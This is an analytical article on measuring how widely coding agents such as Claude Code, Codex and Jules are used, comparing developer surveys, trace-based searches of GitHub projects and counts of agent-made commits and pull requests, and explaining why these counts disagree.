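DORA, a Google research program that studies how companies develop software, asked respondents in 2025 how often they had used "agent mode" in the previous three months. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) defines this as "AI autonomously operating in the background", possibly changing things without direct oversight. DORA asked separately about chat, code completion and a "collaborative" mode for broad, coordinated code changes. A developer who watches Claude Code work and approves its edits could reasonably choose the collaborative mode. DORA's question would then give a lower figure for agents than JetBrains' question, even if the same people answered both.

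*AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) is based on responses from more than 900 subscribers to The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely Orosz's newsletter for software engineers. Claude Code had become the dominant tool among them, nearly as widespread as Copilot had been among the newsletter's respondents in spring 2023. The most senior engineers used agents the most. Who reads the newsletter matters more here than how the survey defines its terms. The Pragmatic Engineer told readers in the invitation that the survey was about AI tools and promised participants a detailed report, which would appeal most to people interested in the subject. The newsletter's readers had apparently moved to Claude Code by early 2026, while Copilot was still ahead in JetBrains' broader sample.

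Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. The Pragmatic Engineer's *An explosion in software engineers using AI coding tools?* examined a 2023 survey in which 92% of developers said they used AI coding tools at work. Stack Overflow's figure for that year was 44%. Everyone in the first survey worked full-time and had no management role, while Stack Overflow's survey was open to anyone, including students and hobbyists. The questions were also worded differently, so the choice of respondents may not account for the whole gap. A chart that switched from one survey to the other could show a rise or fall that came from these differences rather than from a change in use.

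### When the answers add up to more than 100%

Even a survey with a perfect sample depends on respondents knowing what they did. In summer 2026, JetBrains asked professional developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the past month was written fully by agents, by themselves with some AI assistance, or without AI. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of about 47%, 38% and 27%, which add up to 112%.

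JetBrains attributes the excess over 100% to errors in people's own reports and to its answer options, which were ranges such as 21%–40%. It calculated the averages from the middle of each range, so a developer whose true shares were 45%, 30% and 25% would be counted as 50.5%, 30.5% and 30.5%, a total of 111.5%.

Three accurate answers can add up to at most 100%, but the averages add up to about 120% among the 47% of developers whom JetBrains classes as "AI-assisted coders". Unless "I don't know" answers distorted the averages, some people must have counted the same code twice, which is easy to do when an agent writes a function and the developer then rewrites half of it. JetBrains removed unrealistic responses only if their lowest possible total was above 150% or their highest was below 80%. Someone who chose 61%–80% for both agent-written and AI-assisted code would have stayed in the data,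 although those two shares add up to at least 122%.

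## How many projects show traces of agents

Unlike a survey, a search of repositories for traces of agents doesn't depend on what developers remember or who chooses to respond. Robbes and colleagues have searched a sample of about 128,000 public GitHub projects several times since October 2025. They estimated that between 31.63% and 38.23% of these projects had adopted a coding agent by the end of May 2026. Among projects created after August 2025, the share was already above 70% in early April. In both groups, a project with even one trace counts as an adopter.

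### Which projects are in the sample

GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of projects, and many of them are exercises, copies or experiments that nobody continued. To find projects with real development, Robbes and colleagues used an existing sampling tool that monitors public projects with at least 10 stars. GitHub users give a star to a project they like or want to find again. On August 29, 2025, they downloaded the list and kept the projects that met four conditions:

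- at least 100 commits
- at least 5,000 lines of code, without blank lines and comments
- at least one commit in the previous three months
- not a fork of another project

Only 130,621 projects passed, mostly because so few have 10 stars. Some of these later disappeared from GitHub or became private, and Robbes and colleagues removed about 500 repositories that developers use only to store their personal settings. This left 128,018 projects for the search in February 2026.

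This sample contains fewer than one in a thousand GitHub projects, and they aren't typical. It leaves out an app that someone built with an agent over a weekend and never shared, because the app has no stars. It also leaves out many student exercises written without an agent, and all private company code. It isn't clear whether the rate for GitHub as a whole would be higher or lower. The results describe public projects that some people use and that were active in the summer of 2025.

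### Four kinds of trace

The search uses four kinds of trace:

- **Files** that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md.
- **Authors**, meaning that a commit names an agent as its author or co-author.
- **Branches** whose names follow an agent's convention, such as names that start with "copilot/".
- **Labels** that mark a pull request with an agent's name.

By February 2026, Robbes and colleagues' list of patterns for detecting coding agents had 93 for files, 79 for authors, 20 for branches and 4 for labels. They found the patterns by reading each agent's documentation, looking through repositories that probably used the agent, and testing each pattern with searches on GitHub.

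They need all four kinds because agents work in different ways. The table gives the most common pattern of each kind for five agents, with the number of matches that Robbes and colleagues found across all of GitHub on October 20, 2025. A dash means they listed no pattern, because either the agent leaves no such trace or there were fewer than 250 matches.

| Agent | Files | Authors | Branches | Labels |
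|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | .claude/ (141,000) | Anthropic's no-reply address (2.7 million) | claude/ (20,700) | – |
| Codex | .codex/ (3,300) | OpenAI's Codex address (305) | codex/ (2.1 million) | codex (2.3 million) |
| Cursor | .cursor/ (98,300) | cursor (206,000) | cursor/ (209,000) | – |
| Devin | – | devin-ai-integration (14,800) | devin/ (49,800) | – |
| Kiro | .kiro/ (42,200) | – | – | – |

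A search for signed commits would find nearly all the visible work of Claude Code but almost none of Codex's. Only a search for files would find Kiro, but that search would miss Devin.

Some patterns are too ambiguous to use. The makers of Aider recommend putting instructions for the agent in a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects have a file of that name with rules for human programmers. Robbes and colleagues left CONVENTIONS.md out and accepted that they would miss some Aider users. They kept AGENTS.md, which shows that a project uses an agent but not which one, because dozens of agents can read it.

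### Ignored files, pull requests and bots

Some developers use guidance files but keep them out of the repository by naming them in .gitignore, a list of files that Git should leave out. If a project's .gitignore mentions CLAUDE.md, somebody probably has a CLAUDE.md on their own computer. Robbes and colleagues therefore searched these lists too, and found 5,020 projects that exclude at least one agent file. In 2,606 of them, the .gitignore entry was the only trace in the project's files. An entry is weaker evidence than the file itself, since a developer can copy a whole .gitignore from another project without reading it.

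Pull requests help identify agents such as Codex that rarely sign their commits. The search covers up to 10,000 pull requests per project, starting in January 2025. If the branch name or a label points to an agent, the program marks as AI-assisted every commit in the pull request made by the person who opened it. It counts only the marked commits that reached the main version of the project.

This last step is hard because a squash merge, unlike an ordinary merge, replaces the commits with a single new commit that has its own ID. The program follows such replacements and marks the new commit as AI-assisted. If an agent wrote only one of five squashed commits, the work in all five counts as AI-assisted. Ignoring squashed commits would have avoided this error, but Robbes and colleagues thought it would miss too much real agent work.

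Ordinary bots were active on GitHub long before coding agents. Dependabot, for instance, opens pull requests that update the outside code a project relies on. Robbes and colleagues keep a list of such bots and remove their commits, along with merge commits, reversals of earlier commits and changes that only raise a version number. They classify the remaining commits as AI-assisted if they match a pattern and as human if they don't, so an unsigned commit by an agent is counted as human.

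### Checking the matches by hand

To find out how often the patterns were wrong, two of the researchers looked at about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests that the program had marked.

| Result after discussion | Files | Commits | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly from an agent | 370 | 370 | 397 |
| Borderline | 15 | 19 | 0 |
| False match | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| No longer existed | 15 | 2 | 1 |
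| Total | 400 | 399 | 399 |

The two researchers initially disagreed on 7% of the files, 10% of the commits and 4% of the pull requests. They disagreed on pull requests only when one had found evidence that the other had missed. Most borderline files concerned AI code review, not writing code. A second look at the eight commits classed as false matches turned up evidence that three of them did come from an agent.

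The patterns are rarely wrong in the items Robbes and colleagues checked. But they drew every item from projects that had both file traces and commit traces, and those are the projects most likely to use agents. A false match inflates the adoption rate only when it is a project's sole trace, because it then counts a non-adopter as an adopter. The check doesn't measure how often that happens or how much agent work the patterns miss.

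### From traces to 22%

The table shows the results for February 21, 2026. "File traces" includes entries in .gitignore, and "commit traces" includes commits that the program identified through a pull request.

| | Commit traces | No commit traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File traces | 9,440 | 6,027 | 15,467 |
| No file traces | 12,951 | 99,600 | 112,551 |
| Total | 22,391 | 105,627 | 128,018 |

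Robbes and colleagues' conservative estimate is that 28,418 projects, or 22.20% of the sample, show traces of agents. Of these, 15,467 have file traces and 12,951 have only commit traces.

Only a third of these adopters have both kinds of trace. Searching only for files would have identified 12.08% of projects as adopters, and searching only for commits and pull requests would have identified 17.5%. Each search would have missed thousands of adopters, so some projects that use agents probably have neither kind of trace. This could happen if a developer keeps guidance files outside the project and makes all commits by hand.

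### Estimating the projects without traces

The high estimate is meant to include these hidden adopters. Of the 15,467 projects with file traces, 9,440 (61.03%) also have commit traces. Robbes and colleagues assume that the commit search finds the same share of adopters without file traces. It found 12,951 of them, so there would be about 21,220 in all. Adding the 15,467 gives 36,687 projects, or 28.66%.

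Biologists use the same calculation, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals they can't see all at once. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. The next day she catches 80 fish, and 20 of them are marked. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, so the lake has about 400. In general, the estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals caught both times.

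Here the file search is the first catch, the commit search is the second, and 9,440 projects are in both:

15,467 × 22,391 / 9,440 ≈ 36,687

This equals the high estimate exactly, because the two formulas are the same:

15,467 + 12,951 / (9,440 / 15,467) = 15,467 × (9,440 + 12,951) / 9,440

Putting the high estimate in this form is useful because the weaknesses of the Lincoln–Petersen estimate are well known. It assumes that the two catches are independent, so that a marked fish in the lake is as likely to be caught as any other. On GitHub, this means that an adopter with a guidance file is as likely to have visible agent commits as an adopter without one.

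If one kind of trace makes the other more likely, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. There are two good reasons to expect this. A developer who doesn't want to advertise the use of AI may both keep the files private and turn off signatures. Projects with more contributors are also more likely to have file traces and, among projects with file traces, more likely to have visible agent commits. If the commit search finds only 40% of the adopters without file traces, rather than 61%, the total rises from 28.66% to about 37%.

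Differences between agents can instead make the estimate too high. Devin leaves commits and branches but no files, and Kiro leaves files but no signature, so a project that uses only one of them usually appears in only one of the two searches. This makes the overlap between the searches too small, which raises the estimate.

Guidance files that nobody uses have the same effect, and it could be large. If half of the 6,027 projects with file traces but no commit traces never used an agent, the conservative estimate would fall to 19.8% and the high estimate to 23.1%. The high estimate would fall more because each of these projects raises it twice, once by being counted as an adopter and once by making the commit search appear to miss more adopters.

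Robbes and colleagues call their high estimate a very rough approximation and expect the true rate to be between it and their conservative estimate. That is a reasonable guess, but the true rate could be above the high estimate, and the conservative estimate is a lower limit only on the share of projects with at least one real trace of an agent.

### From October 2025 to May 2026

The researchers have repeated the search as agents spread. The first row below comes from Robbes and colleagues' paper on traces, and the April figures come from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

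| Date | Conservative estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15% | 19% |
| February 21, 2026 | 22.20% | 28.66% |
| Early April 2026 | 26.46% | 32.89% |
| End of May 2026 | 31.63% | 38.23% |

The conservative estimate roughly doubled in seven and a half months. Between the February and April searches alone, the number of adopters rose from 28,418 to 33,783, although the sample lost about 350 projects.

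Part of the rise before February comes from searching for a longer list of known agents. That part is probably small, because the few agents that account for most adoption were on the list from the start.

The series counts all projects that show traces of agents at a given time, so it includes projects that have stopped using them. Developers can delete a leftover guidance file, but a signed commit normally stays in the project's history permanently. Of the projects with visible agent files in February, 21.8% had added them in a single commit and never changed them. Some of these files may work well without changes, but others are probably left over from a short trial.

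Inactive projects distort the rate in the opposite direction. Every project in the sample had a commit in the three months before August 29, 2025, but did not have to stay active afterward. A project whose developers stopped work that September can no longer adopt an agent but still counts toward the total. The adoption rate among projects that are still active is probably higher than the rate in the table.

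### Age and size

*Agentic Much?* uses only file traces for its breakdown by age and size. In February, 12.08% of projects had these traces. The researchers sorted the projects by each characteristic and divided them into ten groups.

| Characteristic | Rate in the lowest tenth | Rate in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 26.37% | 7.96% |
| Lines of code | 6.94% | 15.91% |
| Contributors | 9.71% | 17.88% |
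| Commits | 10.07% | 19.03% |
| Pull requests | 6.57% | 25.15% |

Projects up to about a year old had more than three times the rate of those over 11 years old. Altered Craft's *AI Agent Adoption in Public GitHub Repositories*, a dashboard from a separate scan in October 2025, shows the same pattern. It covers more than 217,000 repositories with at least 200 stars and counts only configuration files. Of the repositories created in 2025, 13.7% had such a file, compared with 4.3% of older ones. The scan is a small independent effort, but its agreement with the larger study suggests the difference doesn't depend on one team's list of patterns or choice of projects.

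Projects with more than 322,000 lines of code showed traces of agents at over twice the rate of those with fewer than 7,500, although many people expect agents to work best in small, new projects, where they don't have to fit their code into a large existing program. Young projects don't explain the difference, because larger projects still had higher rates when Robbes and colleagues excluded projects under one year old, and then those under two years old.

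Part of the size effect, though, comes from counting a project as an adopter after a single trace, since a project with more contributors has more chances to get one. If every contributor had a 1% chance of leaving a trace, a project with two contributors would count as an adopter 2% of the time and a project with 68 contributors about half the time. The observed difference between small and large teams is much smaller than that, so the higher rate in large projects doesn't mean their individual developers use agents more.

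Agents can also make a project larger by adding code, commits and pull requests. This has a limited effect on these figures because the project sizes date from August 2025, before most of the adoption in the series.

### Projects created since August 2025

The main sample leaves out projects that started after Robbes and colleagues downloaded their list, so they drew a second sample in early April 2026, with the same minimum numbers of stars, commits and lines. The oldest of its 12,794 projects were about seven months old.

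| Early April 2026 | New projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
| File traces | 7,680 (60.03%) | 18,768 (14.70%) |
| Commit traces only | 1,510 | 15,015 |
| Conservative estimate | 71.83% | 26.46% |
| High estimate | 76.15% | 32.89% |
| Projects in the sample | 12,794 | 127,670 |

The two estimates are closer for new projects because a larger share of adopters with file traces also have commit traces (73% compared with 65%).

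Project age alone doesn't explain the difference. The youngest tenth of projects in the older sample started in roughly the year before August 2025, and 29% of them had file traces in April, about half the rate for new projects. Developers who started projects in late 2025 and early 2026 seem to have been much more likely to use an agent than those who started projects a year earlier.

It is hard to say how much more likely, because the sample's entry conditions may favor projects with agents. A new project needs 100 commits and 5,000 lines within a few months, which is easier with an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 new projects use agents. If 40% of these reach the minimum in time, but only 20% of the others do, the sample will have 200 projects with agents and 100 without. The measured rate would then be 67% instead of the true 50%. Robbes and colleagues consider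 this kind of bias possible, especially for the number of commits.

The same bias could explain why the newest projects have the highest rate. File traces appear in 72% of the youngest tenth of the new sample and 44% of the oldest tenth. The youngest were only weeks old, so they had to reach 100 commits fastest.

Many of the new projects are also about AI agents. Among their developer-assigned topics, "ai-agents", "agent-skills", "claude-code" and similar terms are heavily over-represented, much more so than in the older sample. People who build tools for coding agents naturally use them, so their habits are a poor guide to those of someone who starts a project for accounting or weather data. The sample's programming languages are unusual too. Among adopters, Rust is twice as common in new projects as in older ones, while Java is less than a quarter as common.

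New projects from established organizations provide one check on this problem. The paper gives rates of file traces for seven such organizations, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Together, they had traces in 76 of 122 new projects (62%) and in about 22% of 2,276 older ones. The 62% is close to the rate for new projects in general, so hobbyists who build AI tools can't be the only cause of the high rate. But all seven organizations sell or develop AI products themselves, and 122 is a small number of projects.

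Extremely active individuals have little effect on the conservative estimate. One developer owned 110 of the new projects with agent traces, more than any organization, including Microsoft. Leaving out all 110 would lower the estimate only from 71.8% to 71.6%.

### The share of commits in adopting projects

The adoption rate counts a project with one agent commit the same as a project with thousands. To distinguish them, Robbes and colleagues calculate a commit ratio, which is the number of AI-assisted commits divided by the total number of AI-assisted and human commits since the project's first trace. They sort projects into five classes. The table covers projects with file traces in April 2026 that had at least ten commits after adoption.

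| Class | Commit ratio | New projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.0% | 23.5% |
| Experimental | under 1% | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| Limited | 1% to 5% | 14.8% | 21.8% |
| Consistent | 5% to 20% | 17.1% | 26.1% |
| Pervasive | over 20% | 41.9% | 20.1% |

The new projects are mostly at the top of the scale. High ratios are rare among older projects in the pervasive class, but among new ones a ratio above 80% is at least as common as one of 30%. Developers also keep revising the guidance files in new projects. More than a third of the new projects with such files had changed them over 20 times, compared with 15% of the older ones, so few of these files can be left over from a short trial.

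The percentages in the table apply only to projects with file traces. Among projects with commit traces alone, the pervasive share is lower, at 36% for new projects and 18% for older ones. If the two groups are combined and divided by the whole sample, agents visibly took part in more than a fifth of the commits in roughly 27% of new projects and 4% of older ones. By comparison, about a quarter of the older projects had adopted an agent by April 2026.

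Large older projects also tend to have lower commit ratios, even though they are more likely to be adopters. This fits the idea that a few people using agents can make a large team's project an adopter without changing who writes most of its code. Among new projects, the pervasive class is about equally common at every size.

Guidance files such as CLAUDE.md show that somebody prepared a project for an agent, but they poorly predict the ratio. Among projects with at least one AI-assisted commit, Robbes and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ratio and the number of guidance files, their length or how often they changed. The strongest of the three correlations was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

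The ratios are probably too low, since they leave out agents whose users turn off signatures. The size of the commits that the program classifies as human is a sign of this. In older projects, the median human commit adds 10 lines and the median AI-assisted one adds 30. In new projects, the medians are 29 and 42. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly write commits three times as large, and suspect that many of these commits are unsigned work by agents. They haven't tested this yet, and young projects may have larger commits because there is more code to write from scratch. If Robbes and colleagues are right, agents do a larger share of the work in new projects than the table shows, and the gap between new and older projects is wider.

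## How many commits and pull requests agents produce

Counts of commits and pull requests measure agents' work more directly than the share of projects that use agents. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests drafted by agents in September 2026. Outsiders can search only public repositories, where they find roughly 9 million a month from the six agents that are easiest to track. Outsiders' counts for a single agent can also change severalfold within weeks, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how much people use it.

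### Counting from outside and from inside

Anyone can search GitHub for pull requests by a particular account. For an early comparison of cloud agents, Willison searched for pull requests by Jules's account, google-labs-jules, and found 35,400, of which developers had merged 27,800. This method works well for agents that act through their own account or workflow, so Amplifying treats its counts for Jules, Devin and the Copilot agent as exact.

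Claude Code and Cursor mostly work under the developer's account, so a search has to look for their signatures. GitHub only estimates the number of matches when there are many. Codex usually doesn't sign commits, but its cloud service adds information to pull requests that links them to tasks, and Amplifying counts those pull requests.

*The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) used GH Archive, a public dataset of GitHub activity, instead of the search. It counted only activity from bot accounts, so it leaves out pull requests that Claude Code wrote but a developer opened. In the 30 days to March 10, 2026, Copilot opened 88,943 pull requests, fewer than ordinary bots such as Dependabot, which opened 403,000.

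GitHub has records of every repository it hosts, including private ones, so it doesn't need to search. It still has to work out which pull requests came from agents, and it can miss an agent that leaves no mark.

### What "started by an agent" means

GitHub published its yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), on October 28. According to EconoTimes, the share of pull requests that began with an agent's first draft rose from 17% in March to above 40% in September. There were 110 million of these pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. NEWSru.co.il's *Более 40% запросов в GitHub делают ИИ-агенты* (2026) describes them as pull requests opened with a draft that an agent had prepared.

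The measure depends on how a pull request began, regardless of who wrote most of its code. A pull request still counts if an agent drafts the change and a developer rewrites nearly all of it before merging, but presumably not if a developer writes the first version and an agent finishes it. A human can also open a pull request that counts, despite the headline of Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

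Rojas adds that the figure is a minimum because it covers only agents GitHub could detect. About 87% of the pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, though a change to two files can still be very small.

### The pull requests GitHub didn't attribute to agents

The published figures are enough to estimate the total number of pull requests. One-sixth of 110 million is about 18 million, and if that was 17% of March's pull requests, the total that month was about 108 million. September's total depends on how far above 40% the share was, so the table shows two possibilities.

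| | March | September, if the share was 40% | September, if the share was 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by agents | 18 million | 110 million | 110 million |
| All pull requests | 108 million | 275 million | 244 million |
| Not attributed to agents | 90 million | 165 million | 134 million |

These totals are plausible given that developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 30, or about 108 million a month. That figure excludes pull requests that were rejected or still open.

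Pull requests not attributed to agents rose by between 50% and 84% in six months. Their number would have stayed at 90 million only if the agents' share had reached 55%, which GitHub is unlikely to have described as "more than 40%". So agents did not simply take over work that people would otherwise have submitted, at least in aggregate.

The remaining pull requests weren't all human work. Dependency bots such as Dependabot opened 7.4% of the recent public pull requests that Amplifying sampled in late November. Some of the others must be agent work that GitHub didn't detect, and developers may have used an agent or code completion partway through. It isn't possible to tell from these totals how much of the increase came from people working without AI.

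Commit totals are even larger. GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits in the year to September, and its engineering team separately reported 7.38 billion for September alone, more than five times the number a year earlier. EconoTimes doesn't give the share of commits made by agents, but it reports that new repositories with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Developers who set up an agent are also more likely to be planning a serious project, so the file itself may account for little of that difference.

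### Whether the 40% includes private projects

EconoTimes says the report's activity totals generally include public and private repositories, but doesn't say whether the agent share does. A comparison with outside counts makes it very likely that the share includes private repositories too.

Amplifying found Claude Code's mark on 17.5% of all new public pull requests on one day at the end of November, and on 1.9 million pull requests in the latest full week, or about 270,000 a day. Together, these figures imply about 1.55 million new public pull requests a day, or 47 million a month. A similar calculation for October gives a total of about 31 million. The six agents that Amplifying tracks weekly had 2.1 million pull requests in the week of October 19, or about 9 million a month, and the calculation assumes these were 30% of public pull requests, as Amplifying's figures by programming language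 suggest.

Even the higher estimate is less than half of the 110 million pull requests that GitHub attributes to agents alone. The outside counts are rough, but public repositories could hold that many agent pull requests only if the counts were too low by a factor of more than two, or by much more if agents opened 40% of public pull requests. Most of the agent pull requests in GitHub's figure are therefore probably in private repositories.

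### How large the share is in public repositories

AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covered a narrower group of about 1 million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical, including those for widely used packages such as Node.js. It counted pull requests with an agent such as Claude Code or Codex as co-author.

| Count | Pull requests covered | Period | Share from agents |
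|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | all, probably including private | March 2026 | 17% |
| GitHub | all, probably including private | September 2026 | over 40% |
| Amplifying | sample of public ones | late September 2026 | 32.5% |
| Amplifying | public, in 32 programming languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| Amplifying | sample of public ones | late November 2026 | 17.8% |
| AI World | critical open-source projects | October 2025 | 2% |
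| AI World | critical open-source projects | May 2026 | 10% |

AI World's share is well below GitHub's 17%, even though its last figure is for two months later. This is partly because AI World counts co-author lines, which are only one of the marks an agent can leave. It also looks at critical packages, which tend to be established projects, and Robbes and colleagues found far fewer traces of agents in old projects than in new ones.

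AI World also found that human-authored pull requests in these repositories rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, then fell for two months in a row after March 2026. If these figures are monthly, a 10% agent share would mean about 44,000 agent pull requests a month alongside 400,000 human ones. That is far fewer than GitHub's totals, but because many other programs rely on this software, these pull requests may matter more than a larger number of changes to hobby projects.

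Amplifying's three figures are harder to reconcile. Agents' share apparently fell by nearly half, from about 30% in October to 17.8% in late November, yet Claude Code's weekly count rose by 19% in the four weeks to late November. Both could be true only if other public pull requests increased enormously.

The sampling method may explain some of the fall. Amplifying takes the 1,000 or so most recent public pull requests and checks each for a mark. At 1.55 million a day, 1,000 pull requests arrive in about a minute. The late November figure comes from 1,990 pull requests in two such batches, so it covers about two minutes of activity on GitHub. One developer's script that opened a few hundred pull requests during those minutes could move the result by ten points or more, whereas a random sample of 1,990 from the whole week would have a margin of error of less than two points.

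However, the 17.5% for Claude Code covers a full day and is close to the sample's 16.9%. The October figure leaves out pull requests in languages that Amplifying doesn't track, which might have a lower agent share. These data can't narrow the agent share of public pull requests in autumn 2026 much further than 18% to 33%.

### Totals that grow faster than they should

Amplifying's all-time total of agents' visible output rose from 136.1 million commits and pull requests on August 24, 2026, to 225.8 million on November 30. Taken literally, these totals mean that agents produced 40% of all their visible output in those 14 weeks, an average of 6.4 million commits and pull requests a week.

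Amplifying says that estimates in the millions can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements. A 30% error would be about 41 million units in August or 68 million in November. The increase was 90 million, so output probably grew a lot, but the average of 6.4 million a week could easily be off by half.

The weekly figures for Claude Code vary even more. The first row comes from Amplifying's August data and the other two from later editions.

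| Week starting | Pull requests | Commits | Commits per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 17 | 514,000 | 2.5 million | 4.9 |
| October 19 | 1.6 million | 11.5 million | 7.2 |
| November 23 | 1.9 million | 3.8 million | 2.0 |

Claude Code's commits more than quadrupled in nine weeks and then fell by two-thirds in five, while pull requests kept rising. If the commit counts were right, thousands of developers would have had to change their habits twice in one autumn. An unreliable estimate for at least one of the weeks is a better explanation. Amplifying describes its weekly series as stable, which is hard to accept for these commits.

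LangPop's *The AI coding tool index* (2026) uses a simpler method, searching public commits for each agent's "Co-authored-by" line. For Claude Code, it found about 130,000 commits in the last week of July 2025 and about 4.1 million in the same week of 2026, a 32-fold increase. These counts have the same problem, though. When LangPop ran the same search for all of July 2026 twice within seconds, it got 9.5 million and then 11 million.

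LangPop's own figures also conflict. It reports 9.4 million Claude Code commits for July, an average of 2.1 million a week, but 4.1 million for the last week of the month. Both totals can be right only if the weekly rate more than doubled at the end of July. Using the July average, commits grew about 16-fold over the year. That average is also close to Amplifying's 2.5 million for mid-August. LangPop recommends relying only on the ranking of the agents and the direction of growth.

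### Commits or pull requests

Counting edits instead of pull requests can change which agent ranks first. In September 2025, developers opened about 82,000 pull requests a week with Codex and 7,700 with Claude Code, according to Amplifying. But AgentPack, a research dataset of agents' edits from April to October 2025, contains 1.07 million edits by Claude Code and 670,000 by Codex. Its researchers checked the edits in copies of the repositories instead of relying on search, so noise probably doesn't explain the difference.

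Codex's cloud service delivers a finished task as a pull request. Claude Code usually runs on the developer's computer and commits as it goes. The developer may never open a pull request, especially when working alone, and counting pull requests misses that work. Agents that commit often get higher totals when commits are counted instead. One example is Replit Agent, which has 9 million commits but no corresponding pull requests.

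Amplifying considers pull requests the fairer unit for agents that open their own, because one pull request is roughly one task. Its all-time figures for commits per pull request are 1.2 for Jules, 2.2 for Copilot, 3.3 for Devin, 24.7 for Cursor and 45.1 for Claude Code. Most of Claude Code's commits probably have no connection to the pull requests in the calculation, so its figure doesn't mean that it needs 45 commits to finish a task.

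The ratio also seems to combine old and new data. It is 188.2 million commits divided by an all-time total of 4.2 million pull requests, but at 1.9 million pull requests a week, Claude Code would reach that total in just over two weeks. The pull request total must be out of date or use a stricter definition than the weekly count. In the latest week, the ratio was 2.0 commits per pull request, similar to Copilot's.

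Counts of the same unit can also differ when they use different marks to identify agents' work. The table compares LangPop's estimates for all of July 2026 with Amplifying's for one week in August.

| Agent | LangPop: commits in July | Amplifying: commits, week of August 17 | Amplifying: pull requests, same week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 9.4 million | 2.5 million | 514,000 |
| Cursor | 480,000 | 428,000 | 89,205 |
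| Devin | 58,000 | 5,054 | 7,845 |
| Copilot agent | 16,000 | 19,819 | 13,954 |
| Codex | 14,000 | not counted | 172,000 |

For Claude Code, LangPop's monthly count is about four times Amplifying's weekly count, as expected. For Cursor and Copilot, the two counts are about the same, probably because LangPop searches for only one form of signature. Cursor, for example, has used at least two since February 2026. LangPop ranks Codex fifth, behind Devin, with 14,000 commits in a month when Codex probably opened more than half a million pull requests.

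Amplifying's index mixes commits and pull requests, which makes Claude Code's lead look much larger. Claude Code's 188.2 million commits are 37 times Codex's all-time 5.1 million pull requests, but its weekly pull requests are only about seven times Codex's. Because commits and pull requests differ in size, totals that combine them, including the 225.8 million, can show that visible output is growing but not how many tasks agents have done.

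### Why Jules fell to nine pull requests a week

The sudden drops for Jules and the Copilot agent in November 2026 probably had different causes, though they looked like a fault in Amplifying's search.

| Week starting | Jules: pull requests | Jules: commits | Copilot agent: pull requests | Copilot agent: commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 17 | 22,843 | 14,293 | 13,954 | 19,819 |
| October 19 | 27,021 | 12,548 | 12,966 | 17,545 |
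| November 23 | 9 | 30 | 170 | 249 |

For Jules, the cause was almost certainly that Google closed it. On October 29, Google announced that it would gradually shut Jules down and move its abilities into Antigravity (Europa Press, *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules*, 2026). Hale's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (2026) also covers the closure.

Jules still made 9,281 signed commits in the week that ended on November 8, 24% fewer than the week before, according to Amplifying's *Jules* (2026). 24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску* (2026) says users could continue their sessions until November 11 and could only view them after that. The article gives the year as 2027, but this is probably a misprint, since a cutoff in 2026 would explain why Jules made almost no commits by late November.

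People really did stop using Jules, but they may have moved to Antigravity or another agent. Even if they all stopped using agents, weekly pull requests from the six agents Amplifying tracks would fall by only about 1%.

Some charts could have shown a false collapse much earlier, because Jules changed how it opened pull requests in late January 2026. Counts that still relied on searching for its bot would have fallen to almost nothing while its use was growing. Amplifying adjusted its measure, and its count rose from 13,700 a week in December 2025 to 230,000 in May, or about 52,000 a week. Tianzhou, who counted only bot accounts, found 2,550 pull requests by Jules in the 30 days to March 10.

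Counts of Jules's commits also became less reliable. In February, Google (2026) introduced a setting that let users take sole credit for Jules's commits. By autumn, Amplifying found only 0.5 signed commits per pull request. A pull request needs at least one commit, so many commits must have lacked the signature or been missing from the search. Developers merged only 62% of Jules's pull requests in those weeks, and commits from unmerged pull requests may be harder to find.

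The fall in the Copilot agent's count more likely reflects a change in the marks that identify its pull requests. GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would merge the cloud agent and two versions of Copilot Chat into a single product. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub presented agent sessions at its conference on October 28 that can move between the web, the command line and the code editor. GitHub would probably not have done this if it were closing the agent. If the merged product opens pull requests under a different name, Amplifying's search would miss them.

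The count of Copilot's pull requests is exact only for those that carry the old mark, but Amplifying's commentary treats Copilot's decline as real because the count is exact. The commentary also seems older than the numbers beside it. It says Copilot's weekly count has "halved since December", when the figures show a fall from 45,000 to 170, and it still calls Jules "the quiet riser".

Copilot's pull requests had earlier fallen from 43,000 a week in early May to about 14,000 in August. At least part of that decline may have been real, because JetBrains' surveys also found a drop in Copilot use at work between January and summer.

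## Agent work that leaves no public mark

Outsiders can see only a small part of what coding agents produce. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests started by agents in September 2026, while the outside counts for October come to roughly 9 million a month, about 8% of that. The true visible share is probably lower, because GitHub can also miss agents. If the share changes, a chart of visible agent work can rise or fall even when developers use agents as much as before.

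### Switched-off signatures and commits made by hand

Some agents sign their commits by default and others don't sign them at all, but users can override the default. Robbes and colleagues note that Claude Code users can turn off its signature and Codex users can change the prefix it gives its branches. A search for branches that start with "codex/" then misses those users' work. Robbes and colleagues also found guidance files in which developers told the agent never to sign commits. This is probably less reliable than changing a setting, because the model has to follow the instruction every time.

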